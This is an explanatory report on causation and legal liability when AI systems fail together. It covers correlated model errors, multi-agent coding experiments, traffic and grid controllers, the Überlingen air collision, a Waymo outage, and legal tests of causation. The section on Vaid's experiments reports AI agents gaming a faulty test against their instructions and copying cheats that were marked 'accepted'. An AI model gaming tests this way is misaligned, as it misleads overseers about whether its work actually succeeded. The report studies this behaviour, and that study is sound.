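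shared mistakes = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Two models that each accept 20 per cent of false claims would both accept about 10 per cent of them if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within a model family. With a correlation of 0.26, the average across families, they would both accept about 8 per cent. Keeping the models in the same family but cutting each one's error rate to 15 per cent would lower the figure further, to about 7 per cent. The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller than the calculated one. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixing families reduced shared mistakes from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent by one method but increased them from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent by another.

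Using a second vendor is therefore weak evidence that a buyer took care. The buyer can test this safeguard by running both models on the same hard cases and counting how often both fail. Chen's reported experiments cost about $270, although an ambulance service would also have to pay experts to prepare realistic cases. A buyer that skipped the test would struggle to argue that a joint failure was unforeseeable. The vendors have a better defence, since each may have sold a model with an ordinary error rate without knowing what the buyer would pair it with.

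### One cheat among many agents

Models can share errors without any contact, and agents that see each other's work can also pick up bad practices. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments used about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Every agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

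Agents running OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put 408 of them in teams of 4 or 16. Each team had a shared record of teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record held only honest work.

Other models reacted very differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid also cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't support a fixed ranking of companies.

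Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of remaining agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

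In these experiments, the cheating rarely started with a single agent that could be blamed. In the teams, 133 of the 408 agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. Removing the sentence would probably have prevented most of the first cheats, far more than removing any one agent would have.

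Even in the networks, the planted cheater was only one of several sources of cheating. At most six agents could see its code in the first round, yet about 21 of the 191 agents (11 per cent) cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail may also have prompted cheating. In another experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

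The agents that copied the cheat also contributed to the failure. Each had the rule in its instructions, and in the first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Persuasion seems to have played no part, because a message from the cheater recommending its approach made no difference. The "accepted" label mattered much more. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent if the record marked it as accepted.

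Rejecting cheats did not always prevent further cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests deleting rejected cheats from the record but did not test this.

The people who wrote the instructions, set up the automatic check and chose the model therefore had more influence than any single agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) argues that under US law a person or company can be liable for carelessly selecting or supervising an AI agent. A claimant could use evidence like Vaid's comparison, because another model on the market was given the same record and did not copy the cheat.

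A group can also settle on a choice that none of its members prefers individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which pairs of agents choose between two words and score points for matching. To simulate large groups, the researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word in every possible situation, then drew choices from those probabilities. Meta's Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay" on its own but leaned towards "gay" in groups of six or more. All four models had nearly the same individual preference between "her" and "his", but for two of the models, groups settled on "her", and for the other two, they settled on "his".

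No single agent starts the practice in such a case, so a search for the culprit among the agents would fail. Larger groups settled on one word more predictably, but for one model and pair of words the outcome became certain only at around 10,000 agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the majority's influence was about as strong or stronger in larger groups, up to 500 agents. A company therefore can't rely on a test of five agents to show how 500 will behave together.

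### Agents that lose track of one another

Agents with the same goal and no bad example to follow can still coordinate badly. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts examine seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. The paper sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups. The first group covers design problems, such as an agent that departs from its role or a system with no rule for when to stop. The second covers problems between agents, such as when one restarts a conversation, drifts off the task or ignores what another has told it. The third covers missing or faulty checks on the result.

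*ToMAS* (2026) reviews a larger collection of 1,642 runs and later studies, and attributes most failures to specification and coordination rather than to weak models. It also reports that simpler systems generally do better than complex ones on the same budget. This comparison matters because a list of failure types cannot show by itself that the group caused them, since a lone agent can also drift off a task or skip a check.

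Newer case studies show how a group can lose information that one member had. In one example from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised each other's estimates and suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence produced a confident probability, although the later agents had never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

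The first agent in that sequence supplied poor evidence, and the later ones did not examine it. If one company built the whole sequence, it matters little to an injured person which agent did worse, and it is more useful to ask why the company gave nobody the job of checking. If different companies supplied the agents, which agent did worse could decide who pays. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that an early error can pass through many exchanges and become hard to trace to its origin, which is why researchers are developing methods of failure attribution.

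### Traffic signals and grids outside their training

Experiments with traffic signals resemble a disaster more closely, because each junction's controller changes the traffic that reaches the next junction. The controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, such as shorter queues. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on ordinary simulated traffic and then blocked lanes at random places.

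One method trained each junction separately. Another added regional controllers that set goals for the junctions below them. The table shows how much travel time changed after the blockages, relative first to each method's results in training and then to the same controllers' results in a test without blockages. The second comparison was calculated by dividing the study's published figures.

| Road network (junctions) | Separate, against training | Coordinated, against training | Separate, against test without blockages | Coordinated, against test without blockages |
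|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid (16) | +61% | +24% | +55% | +9% |
| Cologne corridor (3) | +36% | +92% | +66% | +45% |
| Cologne region (8) | +78% | +195% | +78% | +84% |
| Ingolstadt corridor (7) | +154% | +109% | +151% | +35% |
| Ingolstadt region (21) | +11% | +40% | +16% | −1% |

When lanes were blocked, the coordinated controllers' performance fell further below its training level than the separate controllers' did in three of the five networks. But the coordinated controllers had already performed 14 to 60 per cent worse than in training with no lanes blocked. Allowing for that, the blockages reduced their performance less than the separate controllers' in four networks. Coordination seems to have helped with the blockages, but the controllers that used it were less dependable even without them.

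A simple rule that gives a green light to the direction with the most approaching vehicles sometimes did better than any learned controller. During incidents in the artificial grid, average travel time was 161 seconds with this rule and 187 seconds with the best learned method. In the Ingolstadt region, the separately trained controllers did better than the rule, with an average of 263 seconds compared with 334.

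Training with blockages did not reliably help controllers handle them. Controllers trained on ordinary days often did better, perhaps because the others had adapted to the particular incidents they met. Training on varied ordinary traffic may be more useful. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller trained on one pattern of journeys performed worse under a very different pattern, while one trained on many patterns still beat conventional signals. Even a controller designed to adapt can fail to keep up. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues found errors of up to 22 per cent in one such controller in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025).

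The results for power grids are more encouraging but provide less evidence about emergencies. In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026), controllers that schedule batteries lost only a little accuracy after the researchers rewired the simulated network. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) tested how well controllers kept voltage within limits during outages that were not in their training. A controller given more information about the grid's layout had 6 to 8 per cent fewer voltage violations than another learned controller, but this comparison does not show how much either controller's performance dropped in unfamiliar conditions.

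Training agents jointly does not always help. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026), it barely improved results when up to 16 simulated vehicles shared radio channels. However, each vehicle could already observe everything relevant, which is rarely true in a blackout. Even so, this result would make it hard to call an operator careless merely for training its controllers separately.

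A stronger complaint would be that the operator left a controller running in conditions the operator could have recognised as unfamiliar. *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance* (Taschin and Tonguz, 2025) presents a measure of how far current traffic demand is from the demand a controller was built for. Across 20 simulated scenarios, travel times tended to be longer when this distance was greater, especially with a learned controller. An operator could use such a measure to decide when to switch to a simpler rule, provided it had confirmed by testing that the rule does better on its own streets.

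### How far the results carry to a disaster

None of these experiments combines several owners, physical effects and a sudden shift. Vaid's agents each worked on a private copy of the task, so one agent's cheating never made another's problem harder. In Spain, by contrast, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage at others. The traffic simulations include physical effects and a shift, but one operator owns all the signals. The studies of shared errors use models from many vendors, but those models never interact.

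The findings on shared errors probably apply best to emergency services, since these would buy the same kinds of commercial model. The exact error rates depend on the questions, so a dispatch centre would need its own figures. Vaid's figure of 94 per cent is less applicable because it comes from one model and one kind of programming task. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because it appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two open models.

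The largest gap in these experiments concerns agents whose owners want different things. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts group failures into miscoordination (agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together), conflict (their goals differ), and collusion (they cooperate against other people's interests). Cemri's cases are mostly miscoordination. The copying Vaid describes can look like collusion, but the agents did not need to agree on anything. Conflict hardly appears in the experiments, although a plant owner's choice of a very fast relay is a real example.

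*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents run by one organisation, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents that interact with no common authority. It argues that as control moves beyond one organisation, interactions between agents can cause failures that no owner can prevent alone. Experiments with a single owner can show which instruction or model made a group fail, but not which of several owners should have given way.

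## How do accident investigators find causes without assigning blame?

Investigators cannot rerun a real disaster, so they depend on recordings and on the memories of people who may lose their jobs or go to prison for what they did. Aviation handles this by having one body investigate causes and others decide who is to blame. Europe's power-grid investigators work under a similar arrangement.

### Why investigators leave blame to others

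The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for investigating air accidents. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001) makes preventing accidents the only objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. It defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, so a person's action or omission can be listed as a cause even if that person did nothing wrong.

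ICAO also recommends that countries keep any proceedings over blame separate from the safety investigation. Investigating countries must not release witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and certain other records for purposes other than the safety investigation. However, a country's judicial authorities can order disclosure if they decide that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones.

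The United States has a stricter rule for civil lawsuits seeking damages over accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and some others, and under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, section 1154(b), nobody may use any part of a Board report as evidence in such a lawsuit. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a federal court in Washington state threw out a Board report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove the cause again with their own witnesses. The Board's regulations do let litigants use the separate factual reports that its investigators compile.

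The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout made a similar but weaker promise. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) includes a notice that it does not allocate or imply liability, which it leaves to the authorities in each country. An earlier factual report on the blackout also had a notice, reproduced in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*. Readers can learn from such a notice how to interpret a report, but unlike section 1154(b), the notice does not by itself keep the report out of court.

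The usual reason for these rules is that witnesses speak more freely when nobody can use their words against them. ICAO warns that people may stop talking openly to investigators if their voluntary statements end up in disciplinary or criminal proceedings. The fear has some basis, since a Swiss prosecutor used a published safety report to charge an air traffic controller in 2014, according to SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site. A court acquitted the controller in 2016, four years after the report came out.

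Evidence that protecting people from punishment makes them more open comes mostly from the reporting of minor incidents. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that shielded air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported, and the number of reports rose sharply within a year. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be credited to immunity alone. The evidence also may not apply to disasters, because a controller who reports a near miss on an ordinary shift is in a very different position from one whose aircraft have just collided.

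### Two orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided above Überlingen, a German town near Lake Constance. All 71 people on the two planes died, 69 of them on the Tupolev. The passengers included 52 children, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

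Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft, warns the pilots of traffic and, if a collision threatens, orders them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. Controllers on the ground learned of these orders only if a pilot reported them by radio.

Zurich controllers employed by the Swiss company Skyguide managed that part of German airspace. Two were on duty, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision, as was usual when traffic was light. The other covered the centre's entire airspace from two workstations, listening to two radio frequencies. Technicians rearranging the control sectors that night had put the radar into a reduced mode, and the controller did not know that it would not display visual warnings of conflicts in this mode.

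The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The controller needed to phone Friedrichshafen airport about a late Airbus, and the failed calls took up much of his attention. Two minutes before the collision, a radar alarm alerted a controller in Karlsruhe to the Tupolev and the Boeing. That controller tried to phone Zurich but couldn't get through.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, as the crew began to descend, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order, and the crew kept descending.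 The Boeing's captain followed TCAS and also descended.

The controller saw that the Tupolev was going down, believed the danger was over and turned back to the Airbus. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the Airbus crew was calling the other workstation at the same moment, and the controller missed the message. TCAS issued commands for the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

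The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS orders would presumably have worked too if both crews had followed them. The collision itself was an emergent failure because two safeguards that were each adequate alone gave conflicting orders. The aircraft had first come too close because of an ordinary oversight by an overloaded controller.

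The Tupolev's crew had reasons to trust the controller. Their operations manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were unclear. They had received TCAS training but no simulator practice, because the available simulators lacked the equipment.

BFU listed two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS order. It also listed systemic causes, namely that the rules and instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated having only one controller working at night. Three months after the collision, before publishing its final report, BFU acted on these findings by recommending that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order.

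Some of the findings could only have come from interviews. Most of the Zurich controllers BFU questioned did not fully know which functions the radar lost in its reduced mode. Controllers' assistants said they avoided judging how controllers worked because some controllers resented it. Legal protection is meant to encourage such admissions, although nobody can tell whether the staff would have made them without it.

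### Three ways to set out the causes

The NTSB has to determine an accident's probable cause, which it usually gives in a short statement followed by any contributing factors. If the Board had used the BFU's findings on Überlingen, it might have written that the probable cause was the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it against TCAS, and that contradictory rules and thin staffing contributed. It could also have put the rules and staffing first without changing any facts. A short statement is easy to remember and act on, but readers will take the order of its clauses as a ranking of blame, whatever the Board intends.

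Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, proposed a format in the 1990s that avoids such a ranking. In an AcciMap, the analyst puts the accident at the bottom of a page and places the decisions and conditions that contributed to it on levels above it, from equipment up to government. Arrows connect each item to what it helped cause. The table puts BFU's findings in this form.

| Level | What contributed | What it helped bring about |
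|---|---|---|
| International and national authorities | Unclear and partly contradictory rules on TCAS | Manuals that did not put TCAS first |
| Company management | Skyguide's tolerance of a lone controller; no assessment of the risks of the technical work | No colleague at hand when the workload grew |
| Supervisors and technical staff | Briefings that left out which equipment would be lost; no warning to neighbouring centres | A controller unaware that his visual warning was missing |
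| People at the controls | The controller's attention to the Airbus; the Tupolev crew's choice to follow him | Two aircraft descending towards each other |
| Equipment | Dead phone lines; no automatic link from TCAS to the ground | A late order, and no correction afterwards |

This map has two separate causal lines, one from the rule-makers and one from Skyguide, which meet only in the last minute. If the controller had acted earlier, the confusion over TCAS would have done no harm that night. If the pilots had known to put TCAS first, the thin staffing would probably have caused only a near miss. The map therefore shows two independent places to intervene. It does not show how much each arrow mattered, and two analysts may draw different maps from the same evidence.

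Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller is any person, organisation or machine that gives commands to keep a process safe. Each controller acts on its own picture of the process and needs feedback to keep that picture accurate. If the picture is wrong, an accident can happen even when every part works. In Zurich, for example, the air traffic controller believed the Boeing was flying level.

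CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's procedure for applying the model after an accident. The analyst names the hazard, draws the structure of controllers that should have prevented it, and examines each one. The analyst then looks for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as missing feedback, and recommends changes. For San Francisco, the hazard would be stationary driverless cars that delay emergency crews.

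| Controller | What it was meant to prevent | What it knew | What it did | Why that seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a Waymo car | A collision at a dark signal | The traffic around it, but not the length of the queue | Requested confirmation and waited | A wrong move could kill someone, and answers usually came promptly |
| Remote assistants | Unsafe moves and long stops | The requests that reached them | Answered, but fell behind | They could only work through the requests they had |
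| Waymo's managers | A fleet that blocks streets | PG&E's restoration estimates and the cars' record in smaller outages | Kept the service running until about 5:55 pm | They may have expected the power back soon |
| City dispatchers | Delays to emergency crews | Which crews had reported a blocked route, but not when a car would move | Called Waymo's hotline 31 times, mostly waiting on hold | Waymo had set up the hotline for first responders |
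| PG&E's staff at the substation and control room | Injury to firefighters | That the building was full of live equipment | Cut power to the rest of the substation | Firefighters could not safely go in |

The entries for Waymo's managers and assistants are partly guesswork, because the company has not published what they saw on their screens that afternoon. Even so, several rows share a weakness. The length of the queue determined how long each car would block the road, but neither the cars nor the dispatchers had that information. The dispatchers discovered the problem when they were left on hold. CAST would lead to recommendations such as an alarm for a surge in requests, which Waymo has since added, and a live count of stopped cars for the 911 centre. A full analysis would also cover what the state commission knew about remote staffing when it licensed the service.

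None of the entries is a finding of fault. The column on why an action seemed reasonable explains the controller's actions based on the information it had. A court might still decide that Waymo's managers should have had better information.

### What the courts made of Überlingen

Courts in three countries took up the questions that BFU had left alone, and they reached answers that hardly resemble one another.

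A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the Zurich controller in February 2004, three months before the BFU published its report. The criminal investigation of Skyguide followed the report, according to *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012). Prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees, several of whom blamed the dead controller in court (Swissinfo, *Skyguide trial hears testimonies*).

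In September 2007 the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted three managers and the leader of the maintenance project. The managers received suspended one-year prison sentences and the project leader received a suspended fine, according to SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022). DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reported that the judge found the managers had taken too little care by leaving one controller in charge. The judge also ruled that no defendant could escape responsibility on the grounds that somebody else could have prevented the disaster, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*.

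The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had gone to rest, partly because working alone in light traffic was common practice. It held that practice against the managers, who had the power to end it. Prosecutors had not charged the head of Skyguide because, they said, the head had been unaware of the conditions and was not directly responsible for them.

A civil court in Constance held the German state responsible in a case brought by Bashkirian Airlines, the Tupolev's operator. DW reported in 2006 that the court ruled Germany had never validly transferred the task of securing its airspace to Switzerland. BFU had noted that a letter of agreement made Zurich responsible for the area, and did not list Germany among the causes.

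In Spain, relatives of 30 victims sued two American makers of TCAS, Honeywell and ACSS. Starrantino and Finocchiaro describe the first two rulings. In 2010 a Barcelona court found that the pilot's guide did not make clear that TCAS orders took priority over a controller's, and awarded about $10.5 million. Two years later an appeal court also found the system itself defective. It held the makers solely liable and raised the total to $66.5 million, although a Swiss court had by then convicted Skyguide's managers over the same deaths.

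Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, changed the result again in *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015). It cleared the makers over the design because aviation authorities had approved it and the makers could not alter it without permission, but they remained liable for the inadequate instructions. The court also found numerous and serious failings by Swiss air traffic control. This halved what ACSS owed, because the law in its home state of Arizona makes each party pay only for its own share. Honeywell got no such reduction because New Jersey law does not divide responsibility with someone outside the lawsuit.

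These rulings conflict with BFU's findings less than the list of losing parties suggests. BFU had criticised the makers' instructions and Skyguide's staffing. It also named the Tupolev's pilots as an immediate cause, but they had died and couldn't be tried. Germany's liability came from constitutional law, so no method of accident analysis would have uncovered it. Courts can therefore use a list of causes to decide where to look, but the list isn't enough to predict who will have to pay.

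### Where should an analysis stop?

A root cause is supposed to be far enough back in the chain of events that removing it would prevent a whole class of accidents. Critics object that every cause has its own causes, so the analyst decides where to stop. Rasmussen observed that analysts tend to stop when they run out of evidence or reach something familiar that they know how to fix. BFU stopped at Skyguide's tolerance of controllers working alone at night, and could have gone on to ask why the company tolerated it. A later re-analysis, titled *Final Report*, used established accident-analysis techniques to look for recommendations beyond those BFU made.

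The choice of a stopping point can favour whoever makes it. If a local supervisor could have replaced the burned insulating board, PG&E's search for the lowest level of management that could have acted would stop with that supervisor, even if executives had cut the maintenance budget. Nothing suggests that they did, but investigators following this rule would not find out.

The Iberian panel wrote that there was "not a single root cause". Its simplified tree of causes ends at conditions such as hand-operated reactors and a narrow voltage margin, and does not extend to the people who chose to leave things that way. According to ENTSO-E, the panel included staff from Spain's grid operator and energy regulator, which both had a part in those choices. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, which should have reduced the conflict of interest. ICAO makes a similar compromise in aviation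 by letting an aircraft's maker and operator send advisers to an investigation, because they know the aircraft best.

Defenders of root-cause analysis reply that every inquiry has to end somewhere, and that it should end at a cause somebody can change. A power company, for example, can rewrite its inspection rules but not the state's energy policy. This is a fair answer if the investigators state how they decided where to stop and somebody else examines the higher-level causes, such as state policy. It is much weaker when a company investigates itself and nobody follows up.

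Another complaint is that accounts of the whole system let everyone off. If 20 decisions contributed to an accident, each person can point to the other 19. The British psychologist James Reason did much to popularise such accounts with his "Swiss cheese" picture, in which an accident passes through holes in several layers of defence, but he warned in 1997 that investigators might be going too far in tracing accidents to remote causes. A diagram that shows the Spanish plants' rule-breaking relay settings as one box among many can make a violation look like something nobody controlled.

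Leveson and others argue that explaining an action does not excuse it. An honest CAST entry for a Spanish plant owner might record that the owner set the relay to trip early because this protected its equipment and nobody checked the setting. Such an entry would help a prosecutor more than a verdict of "human error".

Überlingen supports the defenders' case. By looking beyond the controller on duty, BFU drew attention to managers who had for years allowed controllers to work alone, and the Swiss court convicted three of them. But the head of the company was protected by not knowing about these conditions, which shows that such an account may not reach the top in practice. The convictions also depended on a prosecutor and a court. When an investigation leaves blame to other authorities, nobody is held responsible if those authorities never act.

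### Clocks, logs and private data

All the methods depend on knowing the order of events. BFU combined data from the flight recorders, cockpit voice recordings, radio calls, radar and TCAS, and an appendix to its report sets out the last minute second by second on one time scale. The order mattered for the phone calls, because Karlsruhe's alarm sounded 73 seconds before Zurich's main phone system came back on. If the two centres' clocks had differed by slightly more than that, Karlsruhe's first attempts to call Zurich would have appeared to reach a working phone, and the controller would have seemed to ignore a warning that he never received. He did leave later calls unanswered, very probably because nobody had told him that the phones were working again.

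Power companies had not synchronised many of their recorders before the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint inquiry had to fit thousands of records together by hand to establish the order of events, and it recommended making synchronised recorders compulsory. In Spain in 2025, two of the large losses of generation came one second apart, so an error of two seconds in one owner's clock could have made an effect appear to come before its cause.

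In San Francisco, a common time scale could settle whether the cars' trouble began at about 5 pm, as Waymo says, or nearer 3 pm, as the dispatchers' calls suggest. For each stoppage, an investigator would need to know when the car sent its request, when the request arrived, when an assistant opened it, when the assistant answered and when the car moved. A long delay between sending and arrival would point to the mobile network. A long wait before an assistant opened the request would point to too few staff or poor sorting of requests, and a long delay after the answer would suggest that something was blocking the car.

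Some evidence survives only by luck. The impact destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's unit held essential data about both aircraft. No microphone had recorded the background sound at the Zurich workstations, so the BFU recommended that ICAO require one. It also recommended equipment that could replay exactly what a controller's screen had shown. Such equipment would be just as useful for a remote assistant's screen.

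Private ownership of data is a harder problem than faulty clocks. ICAO's rules give the lead investigator unhampered access to all relevant material, including air traffic records. The Iberian panel, by contrast, had to rely on many data providers and did not guarantee that the data were accurate or complete. San Francisco's supervisors had even more trouble getting information. SFCTA reports that at their March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would expand its capacity to respond.

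Based on published figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars nationally, that ratio would be roughly 43 cars per assistant if all 70 were working at once. The actual ratio at 5 pm on 20 December depends on how many were working then, which nobody outside Waymo knows.

Waymo refused first before the state commission and later at the hearing, both times in public sessions held by bodies that could act against the company's interests. A no-blame investigator with a right of access might have obtained more. However, the aviation rules would not necessarily have kept the ratio secret. ICAO's list of protected records includes witness statements and cockpit recordings, and even those may appear in the final report if they are relevant to the analysis. BFU, for example, published how many controllers Skyguide had on duty and roughly when one of them went to rest.

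## When does one system's contribution count as a cause?

A complete set of logs would show which machines acted and in what order. To find which of them caused the harm, someone also has to work out what would have happened if one machine had behaved differently. Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

An event can have many causes under the but-for test. The mass stalling of Waymo's cars required the blackout, the confirmation step and the shortage of staff, so each was a but-for cause. A party can also be careless without being a cause. In *Seth Doull & another vs. Anna C. Foster & another*, Kafker (2021), writing for the highest court in Massachusetts, upheld a verdict for a nurse practitioner who had negligently missed a patient's lung clot. The jury found that the mistake had not caused the patient's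 death, apparently because it believed an expert who said that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing.

The but-for test breaks down when more goes wrong than the harm required.

### Three plants and no but-for cause

Suppose a grid collapses if it loses 1,000 MW or more. Plant A supplies 400 MW, plant B 700 MW and plant C 900 MW. All three have badly set relays, which trip at the same moment for unrelated reasons, and the grid collapses.

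If only A of the three plants had stayed connected, the grid would still have lost 1,600 MW. It would have lost 1,300 MW if only B had stayed connected, and 1,100 MW if only C had. The grid would have collapsed in each case, so no plant is a but-for cause, and each owner can truthfully say that losing the other two plants was enough to cause the collapse. Yet the grid would have survived if all three had stayed connected.

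One attempt to repair the test treats the three trips as a single event. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that a combined event can include anything. "The three trips and a burst tyre in Madrid" also passes the test, although the tyre contributed nothing. Another repair describes the harm more precisely, as a collapse after the loss of exactly 2,000 MW. Every plant is then necessary, but only because the description already includes all of them. The same method could make a victim's hat a cause of an accident if the description of the accident included the hat.

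Richard Wright, an American law professor, proposed a different test in 1985, building on work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. Under Wright's NESS test, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. One such set is plant A's trip, plant B's trip and the grid's 1,000 MW limit. It is sufficient because the two trips remove 1,100 MW. Without A's trip, the loss would be 700 MW, which is below the limit, so A's trip is a cause. B's trip is a cause for the same reason. C's trip also passes the test in a set with A's trip and the limit, because the loss is 1,300 MW with C's trip and 400 MW without it.

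We can test A without pretending that C stayed connected. We leave C's trip out of the set, much as a proof leaves out facts it does not need. In Wright and Puppe's voting version of this example, three directors vote for a harmful decision that needed only two votes, and each vote is a cause.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reached a similar result by another route. They start from a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each event depends on others. For the three plants, let *a*, *b* and *c* equal 1 if the plant trips and 0 if it stays connected:

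lost power = 400*a* + 700*b* + 900*c*

The grid collapses if it loses 1,000 MW or more. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some setting of the other events, called a contingency. If B stays connected, the grid loses 1,300 MW when A trips and 900 MW when it does not, so A is a cause. Similar contingencies make B and C causes. Further conditions rule out contingencies so artificial that any event would count as a cause.

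In 2015, Halpern tightened the definition so that the test can hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. A no longer counts as a cause by itself, because B did trip and the test can't assume otherwise. Two of the three plants would have had to stay connected to save the grid, so the cause is now a pair of plants, and each plant belongs to such a pair. The change matters less in court than in logic, because both versions tie every plant to the collapse. None of these tests quantifies a plant's share of the blame, which takes a separate calculation.

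### When one trip triggers the next

Now suppose that only A's relay trips independently. The loss of A raises the voltage at B, which trips B's relay, and the loss of B trips C's. The same three plants disconnect, and the grid loses the same 2,000 MW.

Without A's trip, nothing would have happened. If B's relay had held, C would have stayed connected too, and the grid would have lost only 400 MW. If C's relay had held, the grid would still have lost 1,100 MW and collapsed. A and B are therefore but-for causes of the collapse and C is not, although it is the largest plant.

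Whether C is a NESS cause depends on timing. If the grid collapsed as soon as the loss passed 1,000 MW, it was already down when C tripped. C is then not a cause, like a fire that reaches a house after another fire has burned it down. But suppose batteries fill the gap for one second after A trips, and B and C both trip within that second. When the batteries run out, all three losses reach the grid together, and C belongs to a sufficient set with A.

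| Test | Independent trips | Cascade, grid down before C trips | Cascade, batteries delay the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | None | A and B | A and B |
| NESS | A, B and C | A and B | A, B and C |
| Halpern and Pearl's earlier version | A, B and C | A and B, if the model includes the order of events | A, B and C |
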